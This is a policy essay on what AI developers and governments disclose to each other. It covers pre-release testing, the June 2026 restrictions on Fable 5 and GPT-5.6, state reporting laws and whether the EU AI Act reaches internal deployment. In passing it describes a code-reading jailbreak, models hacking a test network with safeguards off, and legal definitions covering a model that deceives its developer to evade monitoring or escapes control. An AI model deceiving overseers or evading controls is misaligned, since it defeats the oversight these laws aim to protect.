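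The result supports the worry about excessive caution, at least for regulators that rely on outside tests. But in this model, a company that stays out of the market has no other use for its product, whereas a real developer could use it internally. A licence that kept every unsafe AI model off the market might therefore leave some in use where the regulator can't see them.

Governments may also be inclined to regulate the companies they can see most easily, often the customers that build products on a model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist company that adapts its technology. Weak safety rules imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe. This could happen if the developer does less safety work, expecting the law to make the specialist do it.

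#### Claims that pay

Companies have reasons to overstate the safety of their models to customers and regulators, but they can also gain from overstating danger. A warning that a model could break into any network also advertises its ability, helps justify a high price, and may lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Outsiders should therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake. For instance, when Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as dangerous, its partners could confirm that the software flaws the model had found were real.

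A company risks little by making promises about future safety if it can withdraw them later. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a review in which no company scored above a C+. Its evaluators concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The grades reflect the reviewers' judgement, but anyone can check whether a published commitment was weakened by comparing the old and new versions of the policy. An official who predicts a company's behaviour from its promises should also ask what the company would lose by breaking them.

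### What companies don't know about governments

Governments keep information from companies too. A developer may not know what rules the government is preparing, how an agency will use a model it buys, or which test results would lead officials to object. The US government, for example, has not published its framework for testing models. Companies that have to guess may become too cautious, or may rush to release a model before officials decide.

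Some of this secrecy protects the tests. If developers knew the questions, they could train their models to answer them, and the scores would mean little. But a government can publish its criteria and still keep its questions secret, just as learner drivers know what the examiner will assess but not the route.

Secrecy about use is harder to reduce. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) argue that states have strategic reasons to conceal how they use AI in diplomacy, intelligence and security, including the tasks, the models and the standards they judge them by. Suppliers also have commercial and contractual reasons to say little. The most consequential uses therefore tend to be the least visible. Pozniak and Sania screened nearly 80,000 research records for work on evaluating AI in foreign policy and found only 12 relevant papers.

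A developer can lose track of how its own model is used. A missile strike on a girls' school in Iran killed around 120 pupils, and the Washington Post reported a link to Anthropic's technology. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role, he said he did not know how its system had been used. He added that even if it had been used in the strike, this would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

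A law that requires companies to report how customers use their models would reveal little in such a case, because the company does not know. The government agency that used the model has that information, but a civilian regulator or a legislature may know no more than the company does.

### When secrecy is justified

Some information would do harm if everyone had it. Details of an unrepaired software flaw help attackers, and a full account of how someone might misuse a model could serve as instructions. Like Charnock and colleagues, participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured giving such details only to trusted bodies. They also suggested that a risk model's structure, meaning the steps that could lead to harm, may often be more useful to others than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere.

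Commercial secrets can be treated similarly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers report to government but not to competitors. A report on a safety incident would describe the dangerous use and leave out the model's design, training methods and data. Other developers could receive a version without the company's name, while government bodies that can keep information secure would know which company's model it was.

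Secrecy can also let bad work go unnoticed. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws on the history of computer security, where companies once fought the researchers who found flaws in their products and later set up procedures to receive their reports. Outside scrutiny made the products stronger. Many AI companies' terms of service still forbid or discourage such research. The transparency index also gives some reason to doubt broad appeals to security. Anthropic and Google had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions, yet they were among the eight of 13 developers that described how they protect their model weights from theft.

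Companies usually have stronger reasons to keep technical details secret than to hide a deployment's general purpose. An attacker learns little from knowing that a developer sells a model to insurers to find contradictions in claims. A rival might learn a good deal, but the developer could still tell the insurance regulator in confidence.

Confidentiality doesn't remove the fear that the regulator itself will act on what it learns. Workshop participants therefore suggested safe harbours, which protect companies from some of the legal consequences of what they report. In the example of the four companies, cutting the cost of disclosure from 0.6 to 0.4 would lead company 2 to disclose, because it would keep 1.6 instead of the 1.5 it gets by staying silent. But a safe harbour that covers too much would let a company escape responsibility for harm by reporting it. A narrower one could protect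 the company from penalties based on the report alone, while leaving it liable for any harm it caused and for failing to fix the problem.

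## What governments learn from early access before a release

Officials can learn more by trying a model themselves before customers get it than by reading confidential reports, which contain only what a company knows and chooses to write down. The developer tells an agency that a powerful model is coming, then briefs officials on it or gives them access. The agency tests the model and sends back the results, and the developer may respond by changing the safeguards, the first customers or the release date. The developer may also change nothing, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI has the legal power to stop a release.

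How much officials can learn depends on the access they get. A briefing tells them what the company has already measured, and an ordinary account lets them test the model only with its safeguards on. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports. There, agencies can compare a model's answers with secret attack methods, which a company could not do alone.

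Anthropic and OpenAI have had agreements with the centre since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

### The American and British testers

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting half of a two-year federal loan, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much. Both sources imply that UK AISI's budget is $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

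The documents that accompanied GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from its American counterpart, CAISSI. That comparison may be unfair to CAISSI, which does some of its work in secret and has a strong technical reputation in Washington. But outsiders can't check, because CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments. Transformer dates the halt to June 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites a July CAISSI verdict on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so the halt either came later or had exceptions. In May, the Commerce Department also removed the description of its three new testing agreements from its website.

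UK AISI still publishes results, and it has better access to people who can act on them. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI has struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. Officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in.

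### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects government networks and spies on foreign communications, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

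The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access.

President Trump's AI executive order gives the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the timing the same way. Press accounts differ on when the access begins. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes 30 days of access before a model becomes public.

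Suppose a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. Under the order, officials could have it from 30 January, 30 days before the partners. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, officials would get it on 2 March, a day after the partners and too late to help choose them. The order doesn't limit how long the partner stage lasts, so public release might come months after officials first see the model. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could give officials three days and still comply with the order's wording.

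Neither reading covers use inside the company. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, the government's 30 days would have begun on 8 March at the earliest, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model widely.

The threshold is also narrow. A model that is outstanding at automating research but poor at hacking could fall outside it, although CAISSI might still test such a model under its own agreements. The order also doesn't include a step at which officials can object to a release. It doesn't specify what should happen after a worrying test result, and it states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance.

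### The interventions of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, a week after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. Amazon researchers had found the problem, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*. Anthropic said a demonstration had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other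 public models could find without a jailbreak.

Early access had not prevented this. In the weeks before release, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable's safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, but Anthropic warned at release that narrower jailbreaks would remain possible. The testers had learned a good deal about the strength of the safeguards, but without an agreed standard for them to meet.

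Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the decision as arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. By Transformer's account, the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the centre's evaluations had little influence. More thorough tests would not have helped much if the people deciding were not relying on them.

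The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules normally control the transfer of particular goods and technologies, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review calls them an awkward fit for access to a hosted model. The Commerce Department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights depended on a rule that the department rescinded in May 2025.

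On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government. It also reports that both models returned to global access, but according to the National Law Review, Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions in July.

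#### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had briefed the government on its plans for GPT-5.6 and on what the models could do. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter, it released the models only to a small group of customers. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been planning an open launch.

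Accounts of who chose the customers differ. OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. The Next Web (2026) reported that officials had individually approved about 20 names, and Fortune (2026) also described the first users as government-approved customers. A company that sends officials a list and waits for comments could fit either description, but the difference matters because officials who can remove names are choosing customers.

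CAISSI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that no permission was "required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

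The official was right about the text of the order, but a refusal must have looked risky to OpenAI, because when its request arrived the government had just forced the best model from Anthropic, a competitor, off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes that action as an implicit threat to every later model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion from a different political direction, arguing that the voluntary programme works as involuntary preapproval. OpenAI said it agreed because a short preview was the best path to a wide release within weeks, though fear of a shutdown would have led it to the same choice.

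These cases also affect what governments will learn before future releases. Both companies had shown officials their models early, and both had their releases restricted. A developer could conclude that it should share less, or share only when the product is ready and a delay would embarrass everyone. It could also conclude that surprising the government is even more dangerous. In the summer of 2026, it was probably safer to act on the second conclusion, but companies that share for this reason will cooperate only as long as they expect retaliation.

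### An unpublished framework and a voluntary accord

The administration finalised its testing framework by 3 August and invited companies to discuss it the next day, but gave no public details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 9 September a coalition wrote to the president asking him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had seen it. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the large companies had read the framework, but open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview.

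*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) cites export controls on encryption as a precedent for publishing the threshold while keeping the tests classified. For decades those rules stated publicly how long a key could be before the controls took effect, so a company could read them and know whether it had to apply. A small developer with a new model in late 2026 would have to ask the NSA whether it considered the model covered, and might not know to ask.

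On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four layers of control: companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage that leaves room to "codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

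The accord could produce a lot of new information about powerful models, but none of the four layers sends any of it to a government agency. The auditor reports to the company's board. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance, according to the Associated Press. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December and set some dates. Companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will aim to meet by that date to review compliance.

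CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, from October, describes a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

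Critics fear that political staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more money and prominence. The supporters have a point, since the centre's tests had little effect on the decision in June. But when a tester reports to the decision-makers and publishes nothing, no one else can tell whether its findings were changed before they reached the decision-makers.

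### What UK AISI's cyber test established

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a practice network that people or models can attack safely. In every completed run, both OpenAI models took over this one, a simulated company network, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

The conditions matter as much as the score.

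| Condition | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| A hardened network with no deliberately planted way in | The models had to do original security research, so the result says more about real skill |
| Safeguards switched off | The test measured what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer can get from them |
| No active defenders | Staff watching a real network might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it |
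| Extra access at the start, because of a set-up error | A real attacker would first have to obtain that access |

Despite these limits, the test means the public no longer has to rely on OpenAI alone for the Critical rating of both models, because UK AISI said that its result supported the rating. The range also separated models well, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed below Critical in June, never succeeded on it.

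It also shows how quickly models are improving. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April. Two models now succeed on Zero Energy every time, so it can't measure how much better the next one is, and the institute will need a harder range or live defenders.

The public got this evidence almost three months after OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra generally available. Officials may have had results much earlier, but government test results published in December came too late for a bank deciding in September how urgently to repair its systems.

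### Why tests reveal little about uses

A cyber test gives officials some idea of how a model might be used. The low cost of an attack suggests that price alone would not keep many criminals away, and a model that can break into a network can usually help secure one too. But even a cyber test does not show whether customers will mostly attack or defend. OpenAI acknowledged the general problem when it released GPT-5.6, writing that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used".

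Testing before a release can miss rare behaviour, partly because testers try far fewer requests than the public will send. If a model behaves dangerously in one request out of a million, testers who try 100,000 random requests have a (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 90%, chance of missing the behaviour. If the public then sends 100 million requests, it will see the behaviour about 100 times. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and a release of that size can quickly produce a greater variety of requests than any laboratory.

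Real testers do better than random requests would because they concentrate on known dangers, such as jailbreaks. This approach is much less useful for finding new uses. A tester who has never worked in insurance has no reason to try the prompts that would turn a document checker into a tool for refusing claims, and would see nothing alarming in the answers if they did.

Agents are also difficult to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that older tests check only whether an agent reached the right result, such as a correctly booked flight. The agent may still have made a serious mistake along the way, which testers can find only by examining every step. There is still no standard process for doing this in realistic settings.

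Early access gives officials one direct clue about how a model will be used, the list of its first customers. If a developer wants to start with 12 security firms and a bank, officials can guess what it expects the model to do. OpenAI's briefing on its plans could have given a similar clue. Agencies could ask for more such information, including which products the company is preparing and what its own staff already use the model for. Collecting this would cost less than a cyber range, though it would cover only what the company intends.

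### The case for early notice, and the objections

The main argument for early notice is that it gives defenders time to repair software before attackers get the same model. Project Glasswing gave its partners such a head start. The June order also calls for a clearinghouse to confirm flaws, decide which are most urgent and coordinate repairs. The Congressional Research Service compares the order's approach to international controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and sensors.

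Several critics accept some government power over releases. De Mooy considers a security review before release reasonable in principle. The Center for American Progress thinks a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, with disclosure, court review and a possible veto by Congress. Anthropic protested against the June directive but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

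They object more to officials choosing customers. In the Center for American Progress's hypothetical examples, an administration could secretly give a new model to one political party before an election, or hold back one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. Somebody has to choose whenever access is limited, and Anthropic's own selection for Glasswing favoured some firms over others. But officials also award contracts and bring prosecutions, and this administration was fighting Anthropic in court when it blocked the company's models. Publishing the criteria and the names would make favouritism much easier to detect. Anthropic named its main Glasswing partners without obvious harm, so security is a weak reason for secrecy here.

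Delay can also hurt the people early access is meant to protect. OpenAI complained that the restricted preview kept its best tools from cyber defenders, among others. It judged GPT-5.6 Sol better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm, similarly argued that the information behind the Fable directive was worth far more to defenders than to attackers. Delay is less of a problem for large firms, which can be trusted partners and for which 13 days is a short wait. But under the order, organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should also get help with these tools, and few of them would fit on a list of about 20 customers.

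Allied governments have a different objection to the June directive, which treated a British official the same as a foreign spy because both were foreign nationals. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned of the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to the National Law Review. The administration could answer that it must be able to act fast against a serious capability leak and can exempt allies afterwards, though the first exemptions went to US organisations. Including allies from the start also has a practical benefit, since UK AISI has found weaknesses in American models that do not appear in CAISI's published findings. Conner asks whether the secret framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States may be cutting off its best outside source of test results.

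Giving governments early access to models creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems containing sensitive details of models and cyber threats could attract hackers. The order requires protections against theft and insider threats, but a spy who previously had to break into five companies might now find useful material about all of them in one agency.

These arrangements give governments little influence over open-weight models from abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at certain points after the weights are released. Early access matters most for open-weight models, but a Chinese developer has no reason to offer the US government 30 days of it, and the American open-source developers who might have done so were mostly absent when the administration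 previewed its framework.

Early tests of closed American models can still give some warning about open ones. CAISSI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models in May 2026, and in July it rated GLM-5.2 as comparable to an American model from about six months earlier. If those gaps persist, a dangerous ability that officials find in a closed model today could appear within six to eight months in a model that anyone can download. That is enough time to repair many systems. The warning time may be shrinking, however. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which overtook both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard five weeks after Fable's first release. Moonshot promised to publish the model's weights by the end of the month.

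## What companies must report by law

Developers voluntarily let officials test their models early, and they can stop. Reporting laws depend less on developers' goodwill, but they cover only the companies and facts that legislators thought to name. The main reporting laws for powerful models are three American state laws and the EU's AI Act.

No federal law generally requires a developer to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (CNA, September 2026). California enacted an AI safety law in September 2025, and New York followed that December. Illinois joined them on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers run the same models nationwide, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto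 national standard.

### Who reports what

The state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In the EU, the strictest duties fall on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most capable ones. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how those developers can comply.

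| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 | In force |
| Who must report | Frontier developers; most duties only for large ones | Same, for models with a link to New York | Same as California | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| When outsiders get a model | Public transparency report | Same | Same | Model Report to the AI Office |
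| Internal use | Risk summary, normally every three months | Same | Same | Disputed |
| Incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Main recipient | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | EU AI Office |
| Register of developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed yearly | No, but notice of the most advanced models |
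| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The transparency report comes closest to showing the public what a model is for. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires the report to state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. But the law doesn't define how specific an intended use must be, so "analysing long documents" would probably satisfy it, even if the company were marketing the model mainly to insurers.

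Most of the other state duties concern catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Wrongly refused insurance claims don't count, however many there are. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the reports would contain little about military uses like those in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

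The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower still. In most cases, someone must have been hurt or killed, or a catastrophic risk must have caused actual harm. No harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, as long as this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The states also count from different points. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours can begin as soon as a company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose that on 1 March a company's logs strongly suggest an incident, and on 20 March its investigators confirm it. Its report would be due in New York by 4 March. California counts 15 days from when the company discovers the incident, and the company could argue that it discovered nothing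 until 20 March, so its report would be due by 4 April.

The state fines are small for companies of this size, and alone they would not change many decisions. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue averaged $1 million about every 12 minutes. An EU fine of 3% of that nine-month revenue would be roughly $1 billion. Staff at a large developer may still take the state laws seriously, because a lawsuit by an attorney general brings bad publicity and a search through company files.

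Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring a yearly independent audit from 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The act gives no later start date for incident reports or summaries of internal risk, so these requirements appear to take effect with the act in January 2027.

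### Internal use under the state laws

Kwon and Casper examined California's and New York's laws in January 2026, before Illinois had passed its own. They found that both laws address internal use more directly than other frameworks but leave companies a lot of discretion.

A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to how long staff have used the model, how many of them use it, how many systems it can access or how much the company relies on its work. A company whose researchers already use a model to write most of their code could say that they are still trying it out, and so are not yet using it extensively.

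The three-monthly summaries cover internal use of any extent. But the company has to summarise only "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. If it hasn't assessed a model yet because it doesn't consider the use extensive, it may have nothing to send.

Companies also decide which changes to a model are large enough to matter. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could treat each small change to an internal model as unimportant and never have to disclose their combined effect. The statutes are weaker than this suggests, because even a modification that the company considers substantial requires a new transparency report only when the company gives the modified model to a third party.

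When a summary does arrive, officials see the company's conclusions without the test results, methods or incident logs behind them. The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but officials can't tell from the summary alone whether it is false. From 2028, Illinois's outside auditors should be able to compare a summary with the assessment it is based on, because their remit includes the part of the act that requires the summaries. But they would be checking whether the company followed the law, and would not necessarily test the model.

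The revenue threshold leaves another gap. Suppose a new company raises $10 billion to train a model, then uses the model only for its own research and sells nothing. Because it has no revenue, it isn't a large frontier developer, so it doesn't have to provide a framework, register or submit summaries of its internal use. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but that report may be the first time any of the three states learns of the model. The threshold spares small firms requirements they might struggle to meet. But revenue is a poor measure of size for a company that deliberately keeps its best model private, and a threshold based on spending or compute would work better.

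### Whether the EU Act reaches internal use

The EU's Model Report is probably the most revealing document in any of these regimes. Under the Code of Practice, it describes how the company has used the model and expects it to be used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months. The state laws don't require companies to report their uses or plans in this form.

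The report is due when a company places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore expect European officials to receive much less about a model that never leaves the company, mainly a general description of its safety procedures. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out a reading under which the Act covers most internal use after all. It goes roughly like this:

1. The Act applies to developers that put an AI system into service, and its definition of this includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
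2. A model is only part of a system. To be useful inside a company, it normally needs tools, permissions and connections to other software, and with these it becomes a system.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, states that when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
4. A model that staff use in this way is therefore on the market in the legal sense, even if no customer has ever touched it.

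Kwon and Casper accept that the law can cover an internal model by treating it as placed on the market. The company then owes a Model Report, so their point about missing reports is harder to sustain.

The main objection is that the Act exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development", and a developer might claim this for any model that helps its researchers. Pistillo replies that the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products, and uses EU chemicals law to explain the difference. That law defines scientific research as controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts scaling up production as product research. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a model that writes training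 code for next year's commercial model.

The Act also exempts research and testing done before a system goes into service. This covers early work on an internal model but not its later use, although companies may find it hard to say when testing ended and use began.

Under a more awkward exception in Recital 97 itself, the duties on models don't apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. In the earlier example, the model that writes training code arguably helps to provide a product, so the Act would cover it. The model that trades shares with the company's spare cash could easily fall within the exception. On Pistillo's reading, the Act would then cover the use that matters most for AI safety but miss one of the uses that companies have most reason to hide.

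Both the argument for coverage and this exception rest on a recital, which can help judges interpret a law but can't override its articles. The Act would also probably apply if staff in a Dublin office used the model, and it might apply if staff elsewhere sent the model's results to Dublin. A company that kept both the model and its output in California would have a good argument that the Act doesn't apply.

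Pistillo treats the question as open, which seems right. The reading is persuasive for models that help to build commercial AI, especially because the Commission's guidelines list use in internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But those guidelines are not binding, and a company that disagrees can decline to report and wait for the AI Office to object.

### One model through the rules in 2027

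Suppose the developer of the contradiction-finding model is a large company with offices in all three states and in Dublin. Its staff start using the model to write training code in January 2027. In February they retrain it on the company's private code. Ten insurers get access in April, and the public in June. Nothing goes wrong badly enough to count as an incident.

| Date | State laws | EU, if internal use is outside the Act | EU, on Pistillo's reading |
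|---|---|---|---|
| January: internal use | The company's name on two registers, but nothing about the model | That the company is developing an advanced model; its general safety procedures | Also a Model Report, with past and expected uses |
| February: retraining | Nothing at once | Nothing | An updated report, if the company thinks the change is material |
| April: ten partners | A public report with intended uses, unless the programme is mainly an evaluation | A Model Report, if the company supplies the model in the EU | An update, if the change is material |
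| June: general release | Possibly nothing new | A Model Report by now at the latest | An update, if the change is material |

The company would probably send the states its first risk summary around the end of March. The summary might mention the model and the retraining, if the company assessed either. In California, the company can choose another reasonable schedule, such as every six months, by telling Cal OES in writing. In New York and Illinois, the state has to approve any different schedule.

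In April the company has some choice about what to call its partner programme. Under California's law, giving outsiders a model doesn't count as deployment if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Illinois's law also excludes access given primarily for research. Ten insurers might spend two months running real claims through the model and sending back comments. The company could call this an evaluation and not have to publish a transparency report until June. If it treats April as the deployment, it has to publish the report then, but doesn't have to name the insurers.

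The company could then release the model to the public in June without filing a new report with the states. They require one only for a new or substantially modified model, and the public would get the same model the partners already had. The number of users might rise from a few hundred to several million, but that alone would not require a new report.

On Pistillo's reading, the AI Office would know about the internal coding work months before anyone else in government. It might also learn about the insurers, if the company already expected to sell to them and said so. On the narrower reading, it would learn about both in April or June. An insurance regulator would not learn under any regime that the insurers had found the model good at picking out claims to refuse, because the developer may not know this and the risk is far from catastrophic.

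### Registration and the jurisdiction circle

Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information before it can use its power to demand any. This problem is hardest to escape when a company uses a model only internally. Under the federal bill Kwon and Casper studied, a company that officials had never thought to ask could run a powerful internal model for years, in breach of its duties, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

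In New York and Illinois, a large developer must register with the state before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. It gives its name, addresses, main owners and three contacts, and the state publishes a list of the developers that have filed. Officials then know whom to contact without first having to prove anything about a model, and employees and rivals can notice if a developer is missing from the list. A company that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid fees. The penalty is small for a large developer, but failing to file is much easier to prove than a badly done risk assessment.

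The register only partly solves this circular problem, because it lists companies but not their models. Few firms can afford to train a frontier model, and officials could name most of them without a register. But officials can't name the unreleased models at each firm or say what work those models do.

New York could fix this without a new law. Its office may consider further reporting requirements where they would help safety and transparency. It could ask each registered developer to list the frontier models its staff use and to say what kinds of task each one does, a question taken from Charnock and colleagues. Developers would probably object that the legislature meant the act to deal with catastrophic risk. But the office can hardly judge whether a company has assessed the right models without knowing which models exist.

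### Chinese filings and securities law

China requires companies to report on their services more directly. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most chatbots. The filing records who provides the service, what form it takes and what field it is for, and the Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of the services that have completed the process. Companies that build an application on another company's filed model register it separately with local authorities. Chinese officials therefore have a record of many uses that the model's developer did not choose. Neither the state laws nor the EU's Model Report would produce such a record.

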